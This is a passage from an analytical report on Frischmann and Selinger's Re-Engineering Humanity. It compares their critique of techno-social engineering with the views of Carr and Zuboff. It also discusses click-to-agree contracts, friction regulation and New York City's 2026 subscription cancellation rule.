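The drawback is that the comparison with a machine now adds very little to the test, because the simple machine lacks common sense only by Frischmann and Selinger's definition. Danaher noticed that a list of machine-like traits is likely to reflect what a culture believes about machines. His example was *The Terminator*, where Arnold Schwarzenegger objected to the line "I'll be back" because he thought a machine would say "I will", but language models use contractions all the time. If the baseline is a matter of definition, an experimenter could leave the machine out and test directly whether people can still ask for directions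 or think through a contract.

How predictable a person is also depends on the predictor. A new program might anticipate choices that an older one could not, even though the person has not changed. Frischmann and Selinger suggest that the observer in the rationality test could use machine learning to improve its questions. This would make the observer better at detection, but its results would no longer be comparable from year to year. A study of whether people are becoming more predictable would have to keep the observer unchanged throughout.

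The experimenter must also decide whether participants may keep their devices. Someone who lets a language model write her answers will seem to have plenty of common sense, even if she has little of her own left. Testing her without the device measures whether she could manage alone, which is what Lee's idea of a backup requires. This is probably the most useful form of the common-sense test.

### Free will and the "new humanism"

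The book keeps all four criteria from the 2014 paper and the judgment that only common sense and rationality concern anything fundamental. It adds free will, which one chapter contrasts with engineered determinism, its term for a built world in which people are fully predictable and programmable. Kalpokas read the book as treating free will as the one core trait that separates people from machines. Frischmann told Quartz that surroundings may influence what people do but should leave each of them some choice in being "an author of my own life."

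Free will is even harder to observe than common sense. A woman who returns every wallet she finds is perfectly predictable in that respect, but nobody would conclude that she lacks free will. The authors do not claim to prove that people have free will, but they recommend betting that people do unless someone produces very strong evidence to the contrary. That bet may be wise, but it gives an observer no sign of free will to look for.

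Kalpokas also found the book's "new humanism" very abstract, little more than a call to restore human dignity and autonomy. He wondered whether posthumanist thinkers such as Rosi Braidotti, who question the central place of the human being, might offer better strategies, but he did not say what those strategies would be. The reviewer who regretted the lack of any mention of religion asked whether human values are in more danger when fewer people can draw on faith to defend them.

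Frischmann and Selinger give their fullest account of what they value in *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered* (2020). The paper adapts the book's thirteenth chapter, so it restates their position rather than replying to these reviewers. They distinguish being human, which nobody can lose, from what matters about being human. They write that an enslaved woman is always human and worthy of respect, but that slavery can still take her humanity away. By humanity they mean a set of ideals and capabilities that people build together and pass on to later generations. The distinction lets them say that a technology dehumanizes people without implying that those people deserve less respect.

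Frischmann and Selinger then revise Nozick's thought experiment about the experience machine. Nozick asked whether a person would plug herself into the machine. They replace the machine with a smart world and ask whether anyone should build one that gives every person on Earth the greatest possible happiness at the lowest social cost. They expect such a system to shape people's tastes and lower their expectations, because satisfying people who want little takes fewer resources. They suspect few people would force that life on everyone.

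The philosopher Peter Singer was less sure. When Frischmann and Selinger asked him, he answered that optimum happiness for all sentient beings, forever, would be worth more than democracy. They print his answer but disagree with it, and add that even majority support would not justify building the machine. They argue that people should defer to one another's choices only if those choices are free, so a generation that values its own freedom cannot rightly deny it to the next. They admit in a note that the decision might be very difficult if the only alternative were the world as it is now, with all its misery.

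Frischmann and Selinger conclude that societies should let people pursue different ideas of a good life. They argue that this requires freedom from engineered determinism and a "freedom to be off," the ability to live and develop beyond the reach of techno-social engineering. This leaves room for religious believers, though they still do not treat faith as a source of resistance. It offers less to posthumanists, because Frischmann and Selinger define what is special about people as the power to imagine and engineer themselves, and they set aside the interests of other species as beyond the chapter's scope.

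A note in the chapter anticipates the worries that the authors allow too much variation between cultures and that, by stressing shared values, they overlook differences within each culture. They answer the first by pointing to ideals that many cultures share and that set a moral minimum, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They answer the second by defining "culture" as any group with shared commitments, even a temporary one. The appeal to human rights is a reasonable answer, but the broad definition of culture does not help two groups settle whether, for example, finding one's own way around a city is a capacity worth protecting.

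The chapter does not give a threshold. It comes closest when the authors write that if people "consistently behave like simple machines," society might need to evaluate their environment. They do not specify how often, or in how many parts of life, people must behave this way for it to count as consistent. Full predictability cannot be the threshold, because the authors think people will in all likelihood never reach it and that much can be lost in partial steps along the way. They cite the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argues that a just society must guarantee every citizen a minimum level of ten central capabilities, but they do not offer a comparable list with minimum levels.

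The freedom to be off is easier to apply than the reverse Turing test because it requires examining a system instead of a mind. One can ask whether people are able to refuse the system and what they lose by refusing. By this standard, the Fitbit program at Oral Roberts did better than the school district's activity watches because it let students opt out. Again, though, *Re-Engineering Humanity* does not say how much people can lose by refusing before they are no longer free to be off.

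## The diagnosis and remedies compared with those of Carr and Zuboff

Frischmann and Selinger ask whether the school district's activity watches teach children to accept control. Nicholas Carr, who wrote the book's foreword, would ask what the children stop doing for themselves. Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, would ask who profits from the watches' readings. These concerns overlap, but they lead to different remedies.

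### Carr and the decay of skill

Carr set out his degeneration argument in *The Glass Cage* (2014), a critique of automation. As Danaher reconstructs it, the argument is that mental abilities weaken when people stop exercising them, so someone who leaves trivial tasks to a program may no longer be able to think about important ones. Carr is responding to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilization advances as people learn to do more things without thinking about them. Whitehead compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which need fresh horses and belong only at decisive moments. On this view, a program that handles trivial tasks frees its user to think about important ones.

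Carr's evidence begins with the generation effect, which psychologists discovered in the 1970s. People remember material better if they produce some of it themselves. Someone who completes the pair "hot, c___" will tend to remember "cold" better than someone who reads both words. Later studies found similar benefits for understanding and problem solving. Carr infers that software which removes the effort also removes the benefit.

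Carr cites an experiment by Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues, who used a version of the puzzle in which players ferry missionaries across a river without letting cannibals eat them. Some players had software that showed which moves were legal, while others had no help. The players with help were faster at first, but those without it later solved the puzzle more efficiently and with fewer wrong moves. Eight months later, the players who had worked without help also remembered the solution better.

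The experiment suggests that help can keep people from learning a new task well, but it does not show that help destroys a skill they already have, which is what degeneration means. *The Glass Cage* also describes airline pilots whose manual flying gets worse because the autopilot does most of the flying. That is closer to the evidence Carr needs, but it concerns the decay of one skill, not of thought in general.

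Danaher accepts that skills probably decay in this way but denies that this is always a loss. His bank now sorts his spending into categories and suggests a budget. He no longer keeps track of his expenses in his head, and he saves more money than when he did. To object to AI assistants in general, Carr would have to show that the decay spreads beyond the task, or that it destroys an ability without which life would be much worse.

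Carr has tried to show that the harm from relying on devices spreads, arguing that the internet already leaves people too distracted for serious thought. Danaher finds some support for this in Clifford Nass's research, which suggests that people who constantly work among distractions are less able to focus when they need to. But he does not think this settles the matter, because many tasks are valuable only for their results, and a person who hands these over loses little unless the devices fail. People who are short of money or time also have less attention to spare, so a digital assistant might restore some of their capacity to think.

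Danaher concludes that people should probably avoid an assistant if the task is valuable in itself, the decay is likely to be widespread and the practical benefits are slight. This rule is too permissive because all three conditions must hold at once. It does not rule out using a machine for a task that people value for its own sake if the machine does the task very well. Writing may be such a task, and the rule becomes less likely to apply to it as machines write better.

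Frischmann and Selinger praise Carr's account of how readily people trust automated advice. They cite it in a chapter about the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argue that a tool can literally become part of someone's mind. Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. Frischmann and Selinger accept the theory for the sake of argument but point out that a phone, unlike Otto's notebook, gives other people access and control.

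Frischmann and Selinger add to Carr's argument the concern that a navigation app can steer drivers for someone else's purposes even when their sense of direction is as good as ever. One of them noticed that his app sent him on detours early in the morning, when the roads were empty. After talking to several taxi drivers, he concluded, perhaps wrongly, that the app was probably using him to collect data.

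Carr comes close to this view in his foreword to Frischmann and Selinger's book, where he warns that people are handing intimate judgments to "programmers and the companies that employ them." He calls the book "a reasoned and judicious argument, not an alarmist screed." Kalpokas is a more independent source on this point, because forewords are rarely hostile and Carr had already made a similar case himself.

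### Zuboff and the business of prediction

Zuboff's diagnosis starts with how companies make money. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she recounts how Google at first used records of searches to improve its search results. After the dot-com crash, when investors wanted profits, Google began using records it did not need for improving search to predict which advertisements each person would click. Zuboff calls such records behavioral surplus. Companies use them to predict what people will do and sell the predictions to advertisers, insurers and others.

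Better predictions fetch higher prices, so companies compete to collect more data of more kinds. Eventually they find that they can most reliably predict behavior they have helped to cause. Zuboff's best-known example is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players hunt for virtual creatures in real places. Businesses, including McDonald's in Japan, paid for the game to draw players to their premises. Zuboff argues that when companies influence what people do as well as observe it, people lose the power to decide their own future.

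One reviewer, writing in a journal of science and religion, lists Zuboff's book beside *Re-Engineering Humanity* as a warning about the same cultural trend but does not compare them further. No scholar appears to have compared the two in detail, so the comparison below is this report's own. Frischmann and Selinger submitted their manuscript in the fall of 2017 and could not respond to Zuboff's book, which appeared in 2019.

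| | Carr | Zuboff | Frischmann and Selinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people lose | Skill, deep thought and the satisfaction of doing things well | Privacy and power over their own future | Common sense, free will and the ability to deliberate and relate to others |
| What causes the loss | Automation that removes effort | Companies that profit from predicting and steering behavior | Environments that reward efficiency, whoever builds them |
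| Main evidence | Psychology experiments and accounts of skilled work | Company documents, patents and interviews | Cases, thought experiments and hypotheses that others could test |
| Who should act | Designers and users | Lawmakers and organized citizens | Lawmakers, designers and the public |

The two books are closest when they discuss Facebook. Both examine an experiment in which the company altered the emotional content of users' feeds to see whether the users' own posts would change. Frischmann and Selinger add that the button for labeling a post "excited" or "sad" gives Facebook a coded record of people's moods, which it can use to sell more manipulative advertising. This example would also fit Zuboff's argument. But in a later passage on YouTube's filters, Frischmann and Selinger list four problems with the software before adding that a "more fundamental problem" may be the business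 model itself, which is the subject of Zuboff's book.

Zuboff meets Riggio's demand that critics name who acts and who benefits. She also explains why a company would go from monitoring people to steering them better than Frischmann and Selinger do. But their account fits the case of the school district better, because the officials who chose the watches were not selling predictions.

The three accounts would differ over a hypothetical service that collects no data, charges a fair price and asks each customer to click "I agree" to reasonable terms. Zuboff would have little to object to. Carr might not object either, since reading legal boilerplate is not a skill much worth preserving. Frischmann and Selinger would still object, because in their chapter on contracts they assume for the sake of argument that the terms are fair and still find harm.

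### How a click might train a person

The "I agree" button dates from the days of boxed software, when a customer had to click it before a new program would load. Courts generally upheld these contracts under the objective theory of contract, which treats a person's outward signs of agreement as binding whatever she was thinking. But they also set limits, as in *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), where a federal appeals court found that customers could not reasonably have known about license terms they could see only by scrolling past the download button. Many large websites have since made their contract pages less cluttered.

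Frischmann and Selinger argue in their fifth chapter that the law and design of electronic contracts together teach people to click without thinking. Courts look for a visible notice and a recorded act of agreement, and designers supply both in the way that delays customers least. The terms go on a separate page, which companies can lengthen at almost no cost, and the length discourages anyone who opens it. A woman who looks up the privacy policy on her smart television sees "1/50" at the bottom of the screen and goes back. She sees the same button on websites and phones and responds the same way, although different companies want different things from her. Frischmann and Selinger fear that this habit will spread to decisions that deserve thought.

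They liken this to the work of Frederick Taylor, who studied how factory workers moved in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to make them more productive. They write that Taylor's workers at least knew somebody was managing them, whereas consumers do not. But Taylor acted deliberately, and Frischmann and Selinger say of the button that they "aren't making claims about the intentions of designers." They looked for studies of how companies had refined the button and found very few, so they relied on general research about web design and on informal conversations with designers and lawyers. Their comparison with Taylor's factories is therefore a hypothesis about how the button developed.

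In a favorable review for Jotwell, Nancy Kim welcomes the shift away from the content of contracts. Courts have said that the rules for paper contracts suit digital ones, and Kim notes that one-sided terms can look like a new form of the old problem of weak consumers. But Frischmann and Selinger identify a harm that fairer terms would not cure. Kim thinks the chapter and an appendix on contract theory are worth the price of the book by themselves. (Her review mistakenly calls the chapter Chapter 6.)

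Kim also states Frischmann and Selinger's thesis more boldly than they do. Kim writes in the review that digital contracts "are actually erasing our humanity." In the chapter, Frischmann and Selinger write that reform might be justified *if* the button conditions people and *if* the effects last. Their endnotes label claims that still need testing "Empirical Query," and Kim does not mention these notes.

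### Riggio on the three proposals

Riggio called the description of clicking brilliant but thought it taught readers too little about a cure. Riggio had no faith in the usual remedies either. If companies forced customers to read every word, some would get annoyed, find a way around it and tell everyone else. If legislatures wrote standard terms into law, companies might face more than 100 sets of rules, and users would think about the terms even less.

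Riggio reports that Frischmann and Selinger conclude with three proposals: speed bumps in the contracting process, a general agreement on what individuals and the big internet companies owe each other, and an end to third-party benefits from click-to-contract agreements.

Riggio considered speed bumps too weak because they differ only in degree from making people read everything, and users will resist whatever slows them down. Frischmann and Selinger partly concede this in the fifth chapter. They describe obstacles ranging from a tick box to questions about the contract, and cite privacy and security scholars who found that only substantial ones make people pay attention. Riggio's objection is convincing against a tick box but less so against a question that customers have to answer correctly, particularly if the law makes every company ask one, because customers then cannot switch to a faster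 competitor. They could still have an AI assistant answer for them, which is the kind of outsourcing Frischmann and Selinger worry about.

The general agreement would replace the separate contracts people now make with each app. Riggio hoped it would keep people mindful of their obligations to these companies and the companies' obligations to them. It might also make refusal harder, though *Re-Engineering Humanity* elsewhere defends the freedom to be off. Someone can give up one app fairly easily, but she would lose far more by rejecting an agreement that covers most of the internet.

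Ending third-party benefits is the most radical proposal. When a user accepts a website's terms, she makes a contract with its owner, who often has side agreements to share her data with advertisers and others. Riggio compared the importance of a ban on these benefits to the beginning of the trade union movement, and thought it would outlaw data mining and make the business models of Facebook, Google and Palantir effectively illegal. The claim about data mining probably goes too far, since a shop that studies its customers' purchases to sell them more of its own goods needs no third party. But the ban would hit the trade in predictions that Zuboff describes, which speed bumps would leave largely intact.

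Riggio thought the two radical ideas, which the book barely develops, deserved a book of their own. That is fair, because a reader would want to know who would negotiate a general agreement, and who would pay for free services if advertisers could no longer use the data. Riggio also asked why people treat an unread contract as binding. The objective theory explains why courts enforce a click, but not why the public tolerates it. For an answer, Riggio suggested looking to political philosophers such as John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who based legitimate government on a contract.

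### Friction and free speech

Zuboff urges her readers to "be the friction," by which she means public resistance. Frischmann has used the word for effort or delay that designers deliberately build in so that people stop and think. He and Susan Benesch, who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, addressed the free speech objection in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (2023).

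Their title refers to a doctrine of American constitutional law under which a city may, for example, limit loudspeakers at night if the limit applies whatever the speaker says, serves a significant public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary, and leaves people other ways to communicate. Frischmann and Benesch argue that governments could defend required friction on digital platforms in the same way. A short delay before anyone can forward a message fits the doctrine fairly well, but a delay only for messages about elections would not, because it would depend on what people say. Friction in contracts interferes less with public debate, though a company might object that a compulsory quiz forces it to speak.

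### The New York City rule

On April 15, 2026, Frischmann and Selinger took the argument to New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which had proposed a rule to make subscriptions easier to cancel. They submitted a comment with the computer scientist Moshe Vardi and Sarah Rajtmajer, who teaches information science at Pennsylvania State University, and attached an excerpt from *Re-Engineering Humanity*. DCWP's *Cancellation of Subscriptions* (2026) shows their comment among dozens from members of the public. Most simply supported the rule, and many complained about gyms that would not let them cancel their memberships.

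The four academics agreed that leaving should be as easy as joining, but thought joining was already much too easy. They wanted companies to produce reliable evidence that customers understand the important terms, and cited a 2025 article by Frischmann and Vardi on better digital contracts. They warned that the rule might backfire by giving an illusion of protection and making one-click contracts seem normal.

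This proposal is stronger than an ordinary speed bump because a company could not satisfy it just by wasting the customer's time. It also partly meets Riggio's demand. In 2018 Frischmann and Selinger declined to say what the button's designers intended, but the comment in DCWP's file says that companies use friction "to engineer user behavior and trap consumers." It adds that this supports "surveillance capitalism," which is Zuboff's term, but does not mention her.

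The city adopted the rule without the change they wanted. According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption* (2026), a company must state the price, the frequency of charges and the deadline for canceling before it asks for consent, and customers must be able to cancel as easily as they signed up. The rule does not require the company to check that customers have understood the terms, although the four academics had argued in their comment that clear disclosure followed by a click was not enough. In the notice, DCWP mentions supportive academics "from several educational institutions" but does not name these four or answer their objection.

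The rule took effect on October 1, 2026, with fines starting at $525. DCWP's *Mamdani Administration Announces Landmark Consumer Protection Rules to Ban Subscription Traps* (2026) cites an estimate by the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, that the rule will save New Yorkers between $21.5 million and $162.5 million a year. That is a real benefit, and the four academics acknowledged that the rule seemed like a "radical improvement," at least in the short run. But the estimate doesn't measure whether people will think harder before they subscribe.

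Frischmann and Selinger's worry that one-click contracts will come to seem normal looks reasonable. On New York City's *Click to Cancel* page, Mayor Zohran Mamdani says that anyone who can "sign up with a click" must be able to cancel with one. A company that wants to make canceling slow must now make joining slow as well, and few companies will want to do that. When canceling is easy, a careless click also does less harm, so customers have even less reason to stop and think before clicking.
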